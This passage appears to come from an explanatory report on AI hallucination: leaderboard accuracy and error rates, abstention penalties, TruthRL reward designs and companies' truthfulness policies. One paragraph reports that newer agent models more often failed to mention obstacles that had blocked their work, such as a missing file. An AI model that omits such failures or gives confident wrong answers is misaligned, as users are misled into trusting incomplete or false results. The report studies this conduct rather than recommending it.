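| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The scores from the two dates aren't strictly comparable, because in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement since April is probably larger than the table shows. Some of the questions are public, so companies could train on them, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

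Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November, so Anthropic and Google could each truthfully advertise a first place. Fable gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is better for users who think a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of L = 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score about 18. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in late 2025 all scored below −100 at that penalty, but they were tested on different questions.

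A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a program that always abstains has a rate of 0%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but didn't reach the top three for net score. Together, these results mean that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Companies also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. That fits the finding that rewards for correctness discourage abstention. But comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the products differ in many other ways.

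OpenAI's stated policy doesn't settle which reward to use. Its ranking of replies, which Kalai and colleagues call vague, is compatible with three of the four TruthRL rewards in the table, whose thresholds run from 0.25 to 0.75. A model could meet the October 2026 Model Spec's call for truthfulness about uncertainty either by abstaining or by giving an honest percentage.

Agents can also fail to admit that they couldn't do something. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An unreported obstacle misleads the user much as an invented fact does, because the result looks complete when it isn't.

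These changes are hard to connect to calibration training. The leaderboard lists scores, costs and the amount of text each model wrote, but not how companies trained the models. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate could come from a reward like TruthRL's, from a filter or from its standing instructions. Companies are at least interested in such rewards, since 12 of TruthRL's 15 authors listed Meta as their employer. The paper reports experiments on open models but doesn't show that Meta has trained its own assistant this way.
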